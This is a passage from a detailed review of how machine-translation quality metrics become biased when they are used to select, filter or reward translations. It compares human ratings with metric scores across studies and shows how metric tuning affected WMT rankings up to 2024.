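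Kovacs and colleagues suggest that either the references are poor or Gemini translates as well as people do. The Chinese exception slightly favours the first explanation. The human translation came out ahead in Chinese–English, the one pair where they had used a newer set of references because the original WMT 2023 set contained errors. A difference of 0.14 points in one pair is weak evidence, but it does suggest that better references might have changed the result elsewhere.

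This matters because Kovacs and colleagues cite Gemini's lead over the references as a sign that translation quality has improved, and they use that improvement to explain why choosing translations by a metric no longer helps.

### Earlier studies in which raters preferred the metric's choice

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues tested MBR decoding on news, using a translation model with 375 million parameters. Nine professional translators rated the results with MQM, where lower scores are better. From English into German, beam search scored 2.03, while MBR decoding scored 1.57 with one version of BLEURT and 1.66 with a newer one. Both improvements were significant. From German into English, MBR decoding with the newer version lowered the score from 0.35 to 0.27, but the difference wasn't significant.

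The result depended on the metric. MBR decoding with YiSi, which compares a language model's word vectors for two texts, raised the YiSi score from 85.3 to 86.0, but the penalty from human raters in German also rose, from 2.03 to 2.45. MBR decoding with BLEU was slightly better than beam search, perhaps because the two produced very similar outputs.

Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023), in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, extended the test to four language pairs, with a model of 581 million parameters and 1,024 candidates per sentence. They kept BLEURT as the utility metric and varied how the candidates were sampled. Their preferred method, epsilon sampling, excludes any token the model gives a probability below a threshold, here 2%. They tried it at two temperatures. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so the candidates contain more unusual wording.

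| Language pair | Beam search: BLEURT / MQM | MBR, temperature 1: BLEURT / MQM | MBR, temperature 2: BLEURT / MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 74.4 / 1.36 | 78.6 / 1.04 | 79.6 / 1.26 |
| English–Chinese | 61.9 / 4.77 | 67.2 / 3.61 | 68.9 / 4.40 |
| German–English | 74.5 / 1.43 | 76.1 / 1.07 | 76.4 / 1.25 |
| Chinese–English | 65.8 / 3.61 | 70.2 / 3.02 | 70.1 / 3.38 |

At temperature 1, MBR decoding was significantly better than beam search in all four pairs, with penalties 16 to 25% lower. This is the strongest evidence that choosing translations by a metric can improve them.

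The same table also shows metric bias. Raising the temperature to 2 increased the BLEURT score in three language pairs and barely changed it in the fourth, but human raters gave the outputs higher penalties in all four. In English–German, for example, translations improved over the first 4.2 points of BLEURT gain over beam search, then got worse over the next point. Anyone tuning the temperature by BLEURT would have picked the worse setting in three of the four pairs. Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes suggest that the higher temperature lets the search exploit weaknesses in BLEURT.

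The results in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* were more mixed. Fernandes and colleagues asked people to rate translations from 1 to 5, with beam search as the baseline. They used two large models, each trained on more than 20 million human-translated sentence pairs plus 100 million synthetic ones, and two small models, each trained on just over 200,000 pairs.

| Model and target language | Beam search | MBR with COMET | Reranking with COMET-QE |
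|---|---|---|---|
| Large, German | 4.28 | 4.27 | 4.19 |
| Large, Russian | 3.62 | 3.66 | 3.25 |
| Small, German | 3.68 | 3.79 | 3.67 |
| Small, French | 3.92 | 4.05 | 3.63 |

Human raters scored MBR decoding with COMET significantly better than beam search only for the two small models. They scored reranking with COMET-QE, an early QE version of COMET, below beam search in all four cases, even though the COMET score rose each time. In a separate error count for the large Russian model, COMET-QE reranking produced 80 critical errors and beam search produced 49.

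Freitag, Grangier and colleagues found a similar result with QE reranking. On a scale from 0 to 6, translators rated beam search at 4.47 and the outputs chosen by two versions of COMET-QE at 4.05 and 3.44. Some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source sentence. MBR decoding would have penalised such outliers, but QE reranking does not take into account the consensus among the candidates.

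QE reranking did help in *MBR and QE Finetuning* (Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues, 2023). Using a QE version of MetricX to choose among 256 candidates from a 375-million-parameter model reduced the English–German MQM penalty from 1.42 to 1.29. The study is also one of the few with human ratings of a system that a metric influenced indirectly, through its training data. Finkelstein and colleagues took a model already fine-tuned on human translations, trained it further on a selection of its own translations made with the QE metric, and then ran ordinary beam search. The penalty fell from 1.18 to 1.10.

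Kovacs and colleagues also count *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (Tomani, Vilar and colleagues, 2023) among the studies whose raters preferred metric-chosen outputs. The study used a 551-million-parameter model and BLEURT for MBR decoding. It relied mainly on COMET for automatic evaluation because its methods directly optimised a QE version of MetricX, which might have inflated MetricX scores.

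QE reranking had an uneven record before 2024, so the poor ratings for translations selected with MetricX-QE are not entirely surprising. It is harder to explain why MBR decoding, which had done well with BLEURT in two studies, brought no general improvement.

### Do better translation models explain the difference?

Some of the evidence fits Kovacs and colleagues' suggestion that better translation models leave less to gain. In the first German test by Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, beam search had about five times the penalty of a human translation. In the 2024 test, Gemini's greedy translations into German had a slightly lower penalty than the human ones, so there was less obvious room for improvement. The German results for MetricX-QE also fit. Finkelstein and colleagues found that reranking with an earlier version of this metric cut the penalty by 9% for a model much smaller than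 Gemini. With Gemini, reranking gave a penalty 5% higher than greedy decoding, but the difference wasn't significant. This comparison is only rough because the two studies used different test sets and raters.

A system whose translations are already close to human quality can still improve. In *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, the German–English human translation had a penalty of 1.26, and beam search had 1.43. MBR decoding lowered the penalty to 1.07, below that of the human translation.

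If the explanation is right, choosing translations by a metric should also help more where Gemini is weaker. The human scores don't show this pattern. With MetricX, the largest loss was in Chinese–English, where greedy decoding had the highest penalty, and the largest improvement was in Hindi, where greedy decoding had the lowest penalty. This is a crude check because the texts and raters differed between languages, and the improvement in Hindi wasn't significant.

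Studies that compared models of different sizes gave conflicting results. Fernandes and colleagues found clearer gains for their small models, as the explanation predicts. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues found the opposite when they repeated MBR decoding with a smaller model of 93 million parameters. BLEURT rose slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5, but the human rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55 out of 6. With the larger model, the human rating had risen from 4.47 to 4.67. They conclude that MBR decoding needs a good set of candidates.

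The conflict may come from how the two teams produced those candidates. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues drew them at random from everything the model could produce, including very unlikely translations. Fernandes and colleagues used beam search to produce the candidates for their small models, which avoids most of the bad ones. A metric may help most when the candidates are good enough to choose from but still differ in quality. Neither team tested this directly.

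The earlier gains came partly from better accuracy, though Kovacs and colleagues also attribute them largely to fluency and style. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues counted major errors in German translations produced by beam search and by MBR decoding with BLEURT. With MBR decoding, terminology that didn't fit the context fell from 151 errors to 98, awkward style from 66 to 46, mistranslations from 70 to 58, and omissions from 18 to 7. Accuracy had improved in 2021, whereas in the 2024 study it got worse in German with every metric tested. Having less room to improve fluency would make the overall benefit smaller, but it wouldn't make translations less accurate.

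MetricX doesn't use the source, but that can't fully explain the lost accuracy, because BLEURT doesn't use it either. Leaving out the source may matter more with a large language model, if several of the 128 candidates contain the same fluent but invented content, but the study didn't measure how often that happens.

A simpler possibility is that the results may depend on which metric is used. The earlier successes with MBR decoding mostly used BLEURT, and the 2024 raters never scored outputs chosen by BLEURT. To explore whether BLEURT or another untested metric would have done better, Kovacs and colleagues took the translations that raters had already scored and calculated how well each metric's ranking agreed with the human one, using the other candidates as references, as in MBR decoding. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated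 ones.

BLEURT's agreement was similar to MetricX's. It was higher in German (0.134 compared with 0.089), Hausa and Hindi, and lower in Chinese–English (0.271 compared with 0.289), Swahili and Malayalam. Kovacs and colleagues therefore don't expect that another metric would have produced significantly better translations. They also point out that the check is limited because raters had scored only translations that some method had already chosen. Real MBR decoding with BLEURT would search all 128 candidates and might pick one that no rater had seen.

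Even the best single metric in this check, a smaller version of XCOMET, reached only 0.336 in Chinese–English and 0.134 in German. None of these metrics was good at ranking the translations that remained after selection, so metric error probably accounted for a good deal of each choice.

The sampling method is a less likely cause of the difference, because Kovacs and colleagues used epsilon sampling, as Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes recommended. The other possible causes are hard to separate because the translation model, utility metric, baseline and texts all changed between the earlier studies and this one. To find out whether stronger models are the reason, researchers would have to give the same raters outputs from a weak and a strong model, chosen with the same metric for the same texts.

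The 2024 results also come from one language model, released in 2023, with one prompt format and a fixed number of candidates. Kovacs and colleagues note that other systems or sampling methods might give different results, and that more candidates might improve quality further. They chose each segment's translation separately, so the results may not apply to systems that choose between whole-document translations. Testing this with the same metrics would be difficult, because MetricX accepts at most 1,024 tokens of input and COMET at most 512.

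## Is it enough to judge with a different metric?

Developers who know about metric bias usually tune a system with one metric and report its score on another. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) advise against evaluating a system with the metric it used for MBR decoding, or with the QE metric that filtered its training data. Zouhar and colleagues add that developers should disclose when they use MBR decoding.

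Pombal and colleagues point out that judging with a different metric depends on the two metrics sharing no errors, an assumption that papers often leave unstated. In the idealised formula for the winner's score, the error correlation $\rho$ would have to be zero. They doubt that this holds for learned metrics, which have so much in common.

They looked at one example of indirect influence, filtering training data, and one of direct influence, MBR decoding. For both, they used nine metrics to score translations of the WMT 2023 test sets between English and German and between English and Chinese. Their main analysis covers English–Chinese, where the effects were largest.

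### When a metric filters the training data

The filtering experiment used four copies of Gemma-2B, each trained on 80,000 sentence pairs. The table shows their English–Chinese scores, with the best score for each metric in bold.

| Judge | Random sample | CometKiwi's selection | XCOMET's selection | MetricX's selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 67.79 | **72.99** | 68.54 | 72.08 |
| XCOMET, QE version | 69.47 | 73.23 | **74.75** | 73.81 |
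| XCOMET, with reference | 70.19 | 74.35 | **75.27** | 74.85 |
| MetricX, QE version (lower is better) | 3.93 | 2.59 | 3.30 | **2.44** |
| MetricX, with reference (lower is better) | 3.78 | 2.86 | 2.97 | **2.66** |
| COMET | 76.78 | **79.28** | 77.51 | 78.74 |
| BLEURT | 59.71 | **62.73** | 59.05 | 61.87 |
| chrF | 24.36 | **26.57** | 26.13 | 24.04 |
| BLEU | 21.70 | **26.16** | 24.16 | 23.07 |

On each filtering metric, the model trained on that metric's own selection scored best. The same was true on the reference-based versions of XCOMET and MetricX, although only the QE versions had filtered the data. A developer who filtered with the QE version of either metric and evaluated with the reference-based version would therefore have seen the same preference. Filtering mostly beat random sampling across the metrics, but the best filter was different on each of the three filtering metrics.

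Pombal and colleagues' detailed results for filtering don't support their statement that similar conclusions hold for the other language pairs. In German–English, the QE versions of XCOMET and MetricX each scored the model trained on that metric's selection below the one trained on a random sample. Across the three other pairs, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection had the best score in 26 of 27 cases. Those cases include all the chrF and BLEU scores, and these lexical metrics have little in common with CometKiwi. CometKiwi's selection was therefore probably the best training data, and the bias from filtering was probably small compared with the real differences between the selections. This is an inference from the metrics, since nobody rated these translations by hand.

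### When a metric chooses the output

Pombal and colleagues used Tower-v2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model specialised in translation, for MBR decoding. They drew 20 candidates per segment by epsilon sampling and used a different utility metric in each run.

| Judge (English–Chinese) | Greedy decoding | MBR with COMET | MBR with BLEURT | MBR with chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 | 87.15 |
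| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 | 72.78 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 | 81.16 |
| XCOMET | 87.27 | 87.95 | 87.61 | 86.76 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 | 43.45 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 | 39.14 | 43.97 |

Choosing translations by COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points. Using a version of the model ten times the size, still with greedy decoding, raised it by only 0.10.

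In English–Chinese, a developer checking the gain would have confirmed it with CometKiwi, XCOMET or MetricX but found a loss with BLEURT, chrF or BLEU. In the other three language pairs, all the learned metrics, including BLEURT, showed a gain. The lexical scores still fell, but less sharply. chrF dropped by about 1 point in each pair, compared with 3.48 points in English–Chinese.

### Which segments cause the disagreement?

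Pombal and colleagues then compared the English–Chinese outputs one segment at a time. They first compared greedy decoding from the large and small Tower models to see how COMET and chrF behave when a system improves without any metric choosing its outputs. The two metrics moved in the same direction in more than 70% of segments.

When MBR decoding with COMET replaced the larger model, agreement dropped to about 63% of segments. COMET rose and chrF fell in about a third of segments, so the conflict between the two averages comes from a minority of segments. Where chrF didn't change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average.

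They found a similar but weaker distortion when BLEURT chose the outputs and COMET only judged them. The table shows that COMET's average fell slightly in that case, from 87.22 to 87.06, while chrF fell by 4.32 points. COMET usually falls far more when chrF drops that much. A held-out metric can therefore be inflated even when its average score goes down.

Pombal and colleagues attribute this to the close relationship between COMET and BLEURT. When they ranked translations of the same source by each metric, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings.

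The correlation of 0.75 is not the $\rho$ in the formula. Two accurate metrics would also rank translations alike, so 0.75 combines agreement about real quality with shared error. Such correlations are also a poor guide to choosing a held-out metric. chrF correlated more strongly with COMET than CometKiwi did (0.67 compared with 0.56), but when COMET chose the outputs, CometKiwi scores rose and chrF scores fell. One likely reason is that COMET and chrF both use the reference, which makes their rankings more similar, while CometKiwi shares more of COMET's training and design.

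### Does the distortion also appear against human scores?

When COMET and chrF disagree, COMET may be scoring the chosen translations too high, or chrF may be scoring them too low because they use different words from the reference. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked at WMT 2024, where raters had scored English–Chinese translations from a Tower-v2-70B system that used MBR decoding with COMET.

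They compared Tower, segment by segment, with four systems that they were sure had not used COMET. They did the same for GPT-4, which raters had scored highest in that language pair, and plotted the differences in COMET scores against the differences in human scores. COMET scores were again too high for the system that had used the metric. For a given difference in human score, the COMET difference tended to be larger for Tower than for GPT-4.

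This is the most direct evidence in their analysis, but it comes from one language pair, and they plot the effect without measuring its size. Tower and GPT-4 also differ in much more than decoding. Tower's developers used metrics to filter its training data as well, so the comparison can't separate the direct influence from the indirect one.

Pombal and colleagues also tested the usual precaution of judging with a different metric, as a baseline for a method that corrects inflated scores. On 11 language pairs from WMT 2024, they measured how well each metric reproduced the human ordering of every pair of systems that included the COMET-tuned Tower entry. Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy, compares the p-value for one system's lead in the metric scores with the p-value for its lead in the human scores. It is 1 when the two always match.

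| Metric | All pairs with Tower | Only pairs with the strongest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| COMET (chose Tower's outputs) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |

The strongest rivals were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Replacing COMET with another learned metric brought no improvement in either column of the table, and replacing it with chrF made the ranking much worse. The small differences between the learned metrics could be due to chance, so the table doesn't show that COMET was the best choice. Still, an evaluator who switched to MetricX or XCOMET because COMET was used in decoding would have gained no accuracy.

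### Why rules for interpreting score differences fail

A gain of 1.16 COMET points means little to most readers, so some papers convert such gains into a probability that people would prefer the new system. Kocmi and colleagues provided the conversion in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*. They used a private collection of 6,530 pairs of systems that humans had rated. For each size of score difference, they took the 300 pairs with the closest differences and counted how often the metric and the human raters favoured the same system. They then fitted a curve to the results:

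$$f(x) = \frac{\varphi_1}{1 + e^{-\varphi_2 x}}$$

Here $x$ is the score difference, $\varphi_1$ is the highest agreement the metric can reach, and $\varphi_2$ controls how fast agreement rises. The table gives the score differences needed for three levels of agreement. Its last row shows the changes that Pombal and colleagues measured for English–Chinese when they used COMET to choose the outputs.

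| Agreement with human raters | COMET | CometKiwi | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 1.63 | 2.34 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.73 | 3.05 | never reached |
| 95% | 1.53 | 1.18 | 2.44 | never reached | never reached |
| **Change with MBR by COMET** | **+1.16** | **+0.72** | **−0.34** | **−3.48** | **−4.25** |

The COMET column implies a chance of over 90% that people would prefer the MBR outputs. The chrF column also implies a chance of over 90%, but for the greedy outputs, so at least one of these estimates must be badly wrong.

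The conversion is based on how often metric differences of a given size agreed with human raters in past comparisons. It applies to a new comparison only if the metric's errors are similar to those in the past ones. MBR decoding with COMET favours outputs that COMET overrates, so the same 1.16 points represent a smaller real improvement in quality. For this reason, Pombal and colleagues note that the 90% is probably an overestimate.

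The table would also convert the 2.2-point COMET gain in Kovacs and colleagues' study to more than 95%, although their raters found no significant improvement.

The chrF figure is also open to doubt. Kocmi and colleagues found that chrF behaves differently when a language pair includes Chinese, Japanese or Korean. They also found that lexical metrics work much better for comparing versions of one system than for comparing unrelated systems. A lead of 2 BLEU points matched the human preference about 90% of the time for versions of one system, but only about 55% of the time for unrelated systems, which is barely above chance. Greedy and MBR outputs come from the same model, but choosing by COMET may change the wording enough to make them behave more like the outputs of unrelated systems. The rules also may not transfer to Tower, because almost none of the systems in the collection were large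 language models.

### Can a lexical metric settle the matter?

chrF and BLEU have no training data, so they can't have learned COMET's errors from the same human ratings. This makes them attractive as held-out metrics. But Pombal and colleagues warn that they may be biased against outputs chosen by a learned metric, and leave open how much of the fall in chrF is a real loss of quality.

In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) present human ratings that suggest the bias is real. They used CometKiwi to choose among up to 1,024 candidate translations from five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. Citing the risk of metric interference, they reported scores on four learned metrics (COMET, XCOMET, MetricX and ReMedy) and two lexical metrics (BLEU and chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words).

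Averaged over six pairs of well-resourced languages, scores on all the learned metrics kept rising as the number of candidates grew to 1,024. The lexical scores peaked at around 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly. No small model overtook a larger one on BLEU or chrF++, however many candidates it had. Four bilingual annotators then scored English–Japanese translations using ESA, where 100 is best.

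| Model size (parameters) | One candidate | Best of 1,024 by CometKiwi | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.71 | 62.24 | 16.53 |
| 7 billion | 44.66 | 67.42 | 22.76 |
| 14 billion | 60.22 | 69.84 | 9.62 |
| 32 billion | 67.14 | 73.02 | 5.88 |
| 72 billion | 69.42 | 74.58 | 5.16 |

The annotators scored every model higher when CometKiwi chose its output. With CometKiwi choosing, every model except the largest also beat the next larger model limited to a single candidate. On this evidence, the learned metrics correctly indicated that quality improved, and the lexical metrics understated the improvement.

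Tan and colleagues also found the smallest gains for the two largest models, which is some evidence that stronger models have less to gain. But all of the gains are probably inflated, because the single candidate used for comparison was a random draw from the model, not a greedy translation. Random draws can be much worse than greedy translations, especially from small models. The results therefore don't contradict those of Kovacs and colleagues, whose baseline was greedy decoding. The annotators also saw only 50 segments for each model size, and Tan and colleagues report no significance test.

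In English–Icelandic translation, a serious failure showed up in the lexical metrics but not in the learned ones. As the number of candidates grew, scores on every learned metric rose, while chrF++ fell substantially for all models except the largest. The models were weak in Icelandic and often switched to other languages. In one example, a garbled Icelandic translation scored 0.298 on CometKiwi, while the top score among 1,024 candidates was 0.804, for a translation almost entirely in Chinese.

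The reference-based metrics missed this even though they had an Icelandic reference. Zouhar and colleagues found the same weakness in COMET when they replaced Russian translations with Chinese translations of the same English text. The Chinese text scored 0.536 on average, higher than the 0.463 for fluent Russian sentences with unrelated content. Ukrainian text scored 0.797, not far below the 0.853 for the correct Russian translations. Zouhar and colleagues recommend identifying the output's language automatically, setting the score to zero if it is wrong, and checking the results with BLEU or chrF.

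A large fall in chrF is a good reason to read the outputs, but a small one, as in Pombal and colleagues' German results, could come from harmless rewording.

### Can a language model act as the judge?

Large language models used as judges weren't necessarily trained on WMT ratings, so their errors might differ more from COMET's. Pombal and colleagues tried two of them in Chinese–English, both as utility metrics and as judges. Prometheus 2 is an open model built to evaluate other language models' output, and InstructScore explains the errors it finds in a text and derives a score from them. Higher is better in every column.

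| How the system chose its output | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| MBR with COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| MBR with Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| MBR with InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Each judge gave by far its highest scores to the outputs selected with it, but COMET and chrF scored those outputs below the greedy decoding outputs. Each judge also scored the outputs selected with the other slightly above greedy decoding, so a developer who tuned with either judge and checked with the other would have seen a small gain on the second.

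When used as held-out judges of the COMET system, both models also showed a gain, but a much smaller one than for their own choices. Without human ratings of these outputs, we can't tell whether that gain was real. The test also covered only two fairly small judges and one language pair, so a stronger model might still judge more independently.

Judging with a language model carries another risk if the model is related to the translation system. Kocmi and colleagues advise against metrics built on the same model as the system under evaluation, because language models tend to favour their own outputs. This can bias the comparison even if the developer never tuned on a metric.

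### What can scores show when a metric is the training reward?

Some recent systems use a metric as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model produces several translations, the metric scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) describes three versions of this method, which use BLEU, CometKiwi, or their sum as the reward. Tan and colleagues reproduced some of these models and scored their English–Chinese translations on five metrics. The results show how the choice of held-out metric affects the conclusion.

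| Qwen2.5 model | BLEU | chrF++ | ReMedy | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, no reward training | 30.4 | 26.3 | 62.55 | 3.50 | 70.94 |
| 3 billion, CometKiwi reward | 22.9 | 20.3 | 60.61 | 3.97 | 69.79 |
| 3 billion, BLEU + CometKiwi reward | 34.3 | 28.1 | 61.95 | 3.50 | 71.98 |
| 7 billion, no reward training | 35.2 | 29.7 | 64.59 | 3.10 | 73.62 |
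| 7 billion, CometKiwi reward | 27.8 | 24.0 | 66.36 | 2.43 | 78.01 |

Judging with a different metric works for the smaller model trained on CometKiwi alone. Every held-out metric got worse, so a developer who reported any of them would have noticed the problem.

The larger model is harder to assess. All three learned metrics improved, but BLEU fell by 7.4 points, the same conflict as with MBR decoding. Adding BLEU to the reward raised the smaller model's BLEU score above that of the untrained model, but BLEU was then no longer held out. ReMedy, which wasn't part of the reward, fell slightly. Tan and colleagues reproduced these models because the originals weren't available, and no human rated the reproductions. The table therefore can't show which metrics are right about the larger model.

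*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) reports a more informative set of scores. The paper trained NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages, to translate from English into 13 languages. The reward was the average of CometKiwi and LaBSE, a model that measures how similar in meaning two sentences in different languages are. The main metric was chrF++, and the paper also reported COMET and BERTScore, which compares a language model's word vectors for the translation and the reference.

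They describe COMET as fully independent validation with no overlap with the reward's family. That is hard to accept because CometKiwi and COMET come from the same framework, as a note to their own results acknowledges. The chrF++ scores are better evidence. They rose in all 13 languages even though the reward contained no lexical metric, and a bias against reworded translations would have lowered them. The 600-million-parameter model's COMET scores rose in only ten of the languages, so the related metric was less favourable here than chrF++.

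Garcia-Estrada and colleagues also showed annotators 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages, without telling them which came from the trained model. For Traditional Chinese, where the chrF++ score had risen by 3.94 points, annotators preferred the trained model in 68% of pairs and the original model in 8%. For Bengali, Turkish and Polish, where the score had risen by 1.98, 0.91 and 0.41 points, they showed no significant preference. With only 50 pairs per language, the test could easily have missed a small improvement.

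The Traditional Chinese result may not carry over to other languages, because the original NLLB-200 often mixed Traditional and Simplified characters, and reinforcement learning may have fixed some of that. The difference would be obvious to a human reader and would also show up in the scores of a character-matching metric.

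## How did inflated scores show up in the WMT rankings up to 2024?

At WMT, each team decides whether to use a metric in its system. Many entries have both automatic scores and human ratings, so the results show how metric bias affects a real ranking.

A system's score may be inflated if two metrics rank it very differently, human raters place it well below its automatic rank, or the team reports using a metric to choose its outputs. Only the team's report is direct evidence of interference, but it doesn't show how much using the metric raised the score. Disagreement between metrics, or between metrics and human raters, gives some idea of the size of the problem but can have other causes, since metrics also misjudge systems that nobody tuned on them.

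### Systems tuned on COMET in 2022 and 2023

Nowakowski, Pałka and colleagues (2022) say in *Adam Mickiewicz University at WMT 2022* that they optimised their system for translating between Czech and Ukrainian for COMET. An ensemble of four models produced 200 candidates per sentence, and a model that translates several sentences at a time added another 50. A reranker like the one Fernandes and colleagues tested, with four weights set to maximise COMET, cut the 250 candidates to 50. MBR decoding with COMET then picked the output from these.

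The table shows the scores on the team's development set before and after these last steps.

| Stage | Into Czech: COMET / chrF / BLEU | Into Ukrainian: COMET / chrF / BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 0.862 / 52.3 / 24.29 | 0.782 / 51.8 / 22.64 |
| Ensemble of improved models | 0.907 / 53.8 / 26.36 | 0.852 / 53.7 / 24.85 |
| Outputs chosen with COMET | 0.987 / 53.8 / 25.42 | 0.924 / 53.8 / 24.50 |

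The team's improvements to the models raised COMET by 0.044 into Czech and 0.070 into Ukrainian, and the lexical scores rose too. Choosing the outputs with COMET added a further 0.081 and 0.072, while chrF hardly moved and BLEU fell. This step therefore produced more than half of the total COMET gain. The team had tuned the reranker on these same sentences, which may have exaggerated the COMET gain, but probably only slightly because there were only four weights to set.

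The team also tagged the names of people, places and organisations in the source text to help the models translate them. This raised chrF and BLEU but left COMET about the same. Nowakowski and colleagues attribute this to COMET's low sensitivity to wrong names, which Amrhein and Sennrich had found earlier that year. The team still used COMET to choose the final translation from the candidates, so they may have rejected some translations with names that the models had learned to get right, but they didn't measure this.

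Nowakowski and colleagues report that their systems ranked first on COMET in both directions. The final system also beat the baseline on chrF and BLEU on the test set, so it was very likely better than the baseline. But ranking first on COMET is weak evidence that it was better than its rivals, because they may not have chosen their outputs with a metric. Pombal and colleagues cite this system among the evidence that people prefer translations chosen with a metric, although the system paper's results tables contain only automatic scores.

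The difference between metrics was more visible for another 2022 entry, CUNI-Bergamot, an English-to-Czech system from Charles University that chose its outputs with MBR decoding. *CUNI Submission in WMT22 General Task* (2022) reports that it ranked first on COMET among the constrained systems, which could use only approved training data and models, but third on chrF. The table compares it with two other systems from the same university and gives two COMET scores because the test set had two human references.

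| Metric | CUNI-Bergamot | CUNI-DocTransformer | CUNI-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 65.1 | 66.0 | 64.2 |
| COMET, reference B | 96.0 | 91.7 | 86.6 |
| COMET, reference C | 79.0 | 72.2 | 68.6 |

CUNI-Bergamot led CUNI-DocTransformer by 4.3 or 6.8 COMET points, depending on the reference, but trailed it by 0.9 points on chrF. *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task* (2022) ranked the systems with five versions of COMET, two of which were QE metrics. CUNI-Bergamot's place varied between second and fifth, but it stayed ahead of CUNI-DocTransformer on all five, so trying other versions of COMET would not have exposed the conflict with chrF. The automatic scores can't show whether the five versions share an error or CUNI-Bergamot really was better.

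The 2023 rankings allow a cleaner comparison because Charles University took two finished submissions and changed them to raise their metric scores. *Are We Losing Textual Diversity to Natural Language Processing?* (2024) describes the method, a genetic algorithm that starts with a set of candidate translations, mixes parts of them, makes small random changes and keeps the versions that score best on a weighted sum of metrics. After many rounds, the output can be a translation that no model produced. MBR decoding and QE reranking only choose among existing candidates, so the genetic algorithm can search more widely and has more chances to find translations that the metrics overrate.

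In earlier tests, using a single metric such as chrF harmed more examples than it improved, so the team combined several metrics. At WMT 2023, they applied the search algorithm to one English–Czech and one Czech–Ukrainian submission. Human raters scored the changed translations slightly higher than the originals both times, but the differences weren't significant.

### How AutoRank combined two metrics in 2024

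The 2024 contest had unusually many entries. Research teams and companies submitted 105, and the organisers collected 137 from large language models and online translation services. All 242 were too many to rate by hand, so *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) first ranked them with AutoRank, which combined two metrics. MetricX-23-XL compares a translation with the reference, and CometKiwi-XL is a larger version of the QE metric CometKiwi.

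The two metrics use different scales, so AutoRank converts both to a range from 1 to the number of systems in the language pair. If $N$ is the number of systems, $s_i$ is the score of system $i$, and $s_{\text{best}}$ and $s_{\text{worst}}$ are the best and worst scores on that metric, the converted score is

$$a_i = 1 + (N-1)\,\frac{s_{\text{best}} - s_i}{s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{worst}}}$$

AutoRank is the average of a system's two converted scores. It ranges from 1 for a system that is best on both metrics to $N$ for one that is worst on both.

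The organisers chose two metrics with different designs and underlying language models, hoping to limit the bias of either one. The metrics were also meant to compensate for each other's weaknesses. CometKiwi doesn't use the human reference, so a poor reference can't distort its scores. MetricX does use it, so it should penalise a good translation into the wrong language, which a reference-free metric can miss. The organisers left out BLEU and chrF because of their poor record of matching human ratings.

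This made AutoRank vulnerable to metric tuning in a way that a BLEU ranking would not have been. Because CometKiwi needs no reference, a team could choose its test translations with the same metric that would later determine half of its AutoRank. WMT's rules allowed this, since even constrained systems could use any publicly available metric from an earlier WMT metrics task, such as COMET or BLEURT.

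The organisers warned in their preliminary ranking that some systems may have used COMET or MetricX, for example in MBR decoding, and that such systems would get "artificially higher scores". They did not adjust those scores, but stressed that the human ranking would replace the automatic one.

### Who received human ratings

The human ranking replaced AutoRank only for systems that people rated. For the rest, AutoRank was the official final rank. AutoRank also determined which systems people rated, so an inflated score could affect the contest even where the human ranking was final.

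The organisers planned to have people rate 10 to 15 systems per language pair, using ESA. They treated commercial and research systems differently:

- Closed systems, such as GPT-4 and the online services, had to be in the top third by AutoRank.
- Open systems, which use only freely available software, data and models, had to be in the top two thirds.
- No system qualified if it came after the first gap of more than 1.5 AutoRank points between neighbours in the list.

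Raters in the metrics task used MQM to evaluate two language pairs, English–German and Japanese–Chinese. The human rankings cover 137 of the 242 entries across all 11 pairs.

These rules offer some protection against metric tuning. A system with an inflated AutoRank is more likely to qualify for human ratings, which can then correct its rank. But it can also push another system below a threshold, and that system then keeps its automatic rank without being checked by human raters.

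### CUNI-GA and IKUN in the English–Czech ranking

Charles University entered CUNI-GA in the 2024 English–Czech contest. It tied with IKUN, a research team's system based on a large language model, on MetricX but scored far higher on CometKiwi. The table shows how this affected AutoRank. Its first and last rows are the best and worst systems for this language pair, which set the ends of the scale. CycleL, the worst on both metrics, has an AutoRank of 27.0, so $N$ must have been 27, although the published table lists only 26 systems.

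| System | MetricX (lower is better) | Converted | CometKiwi | Converted | AutoRank | Human score (ESA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
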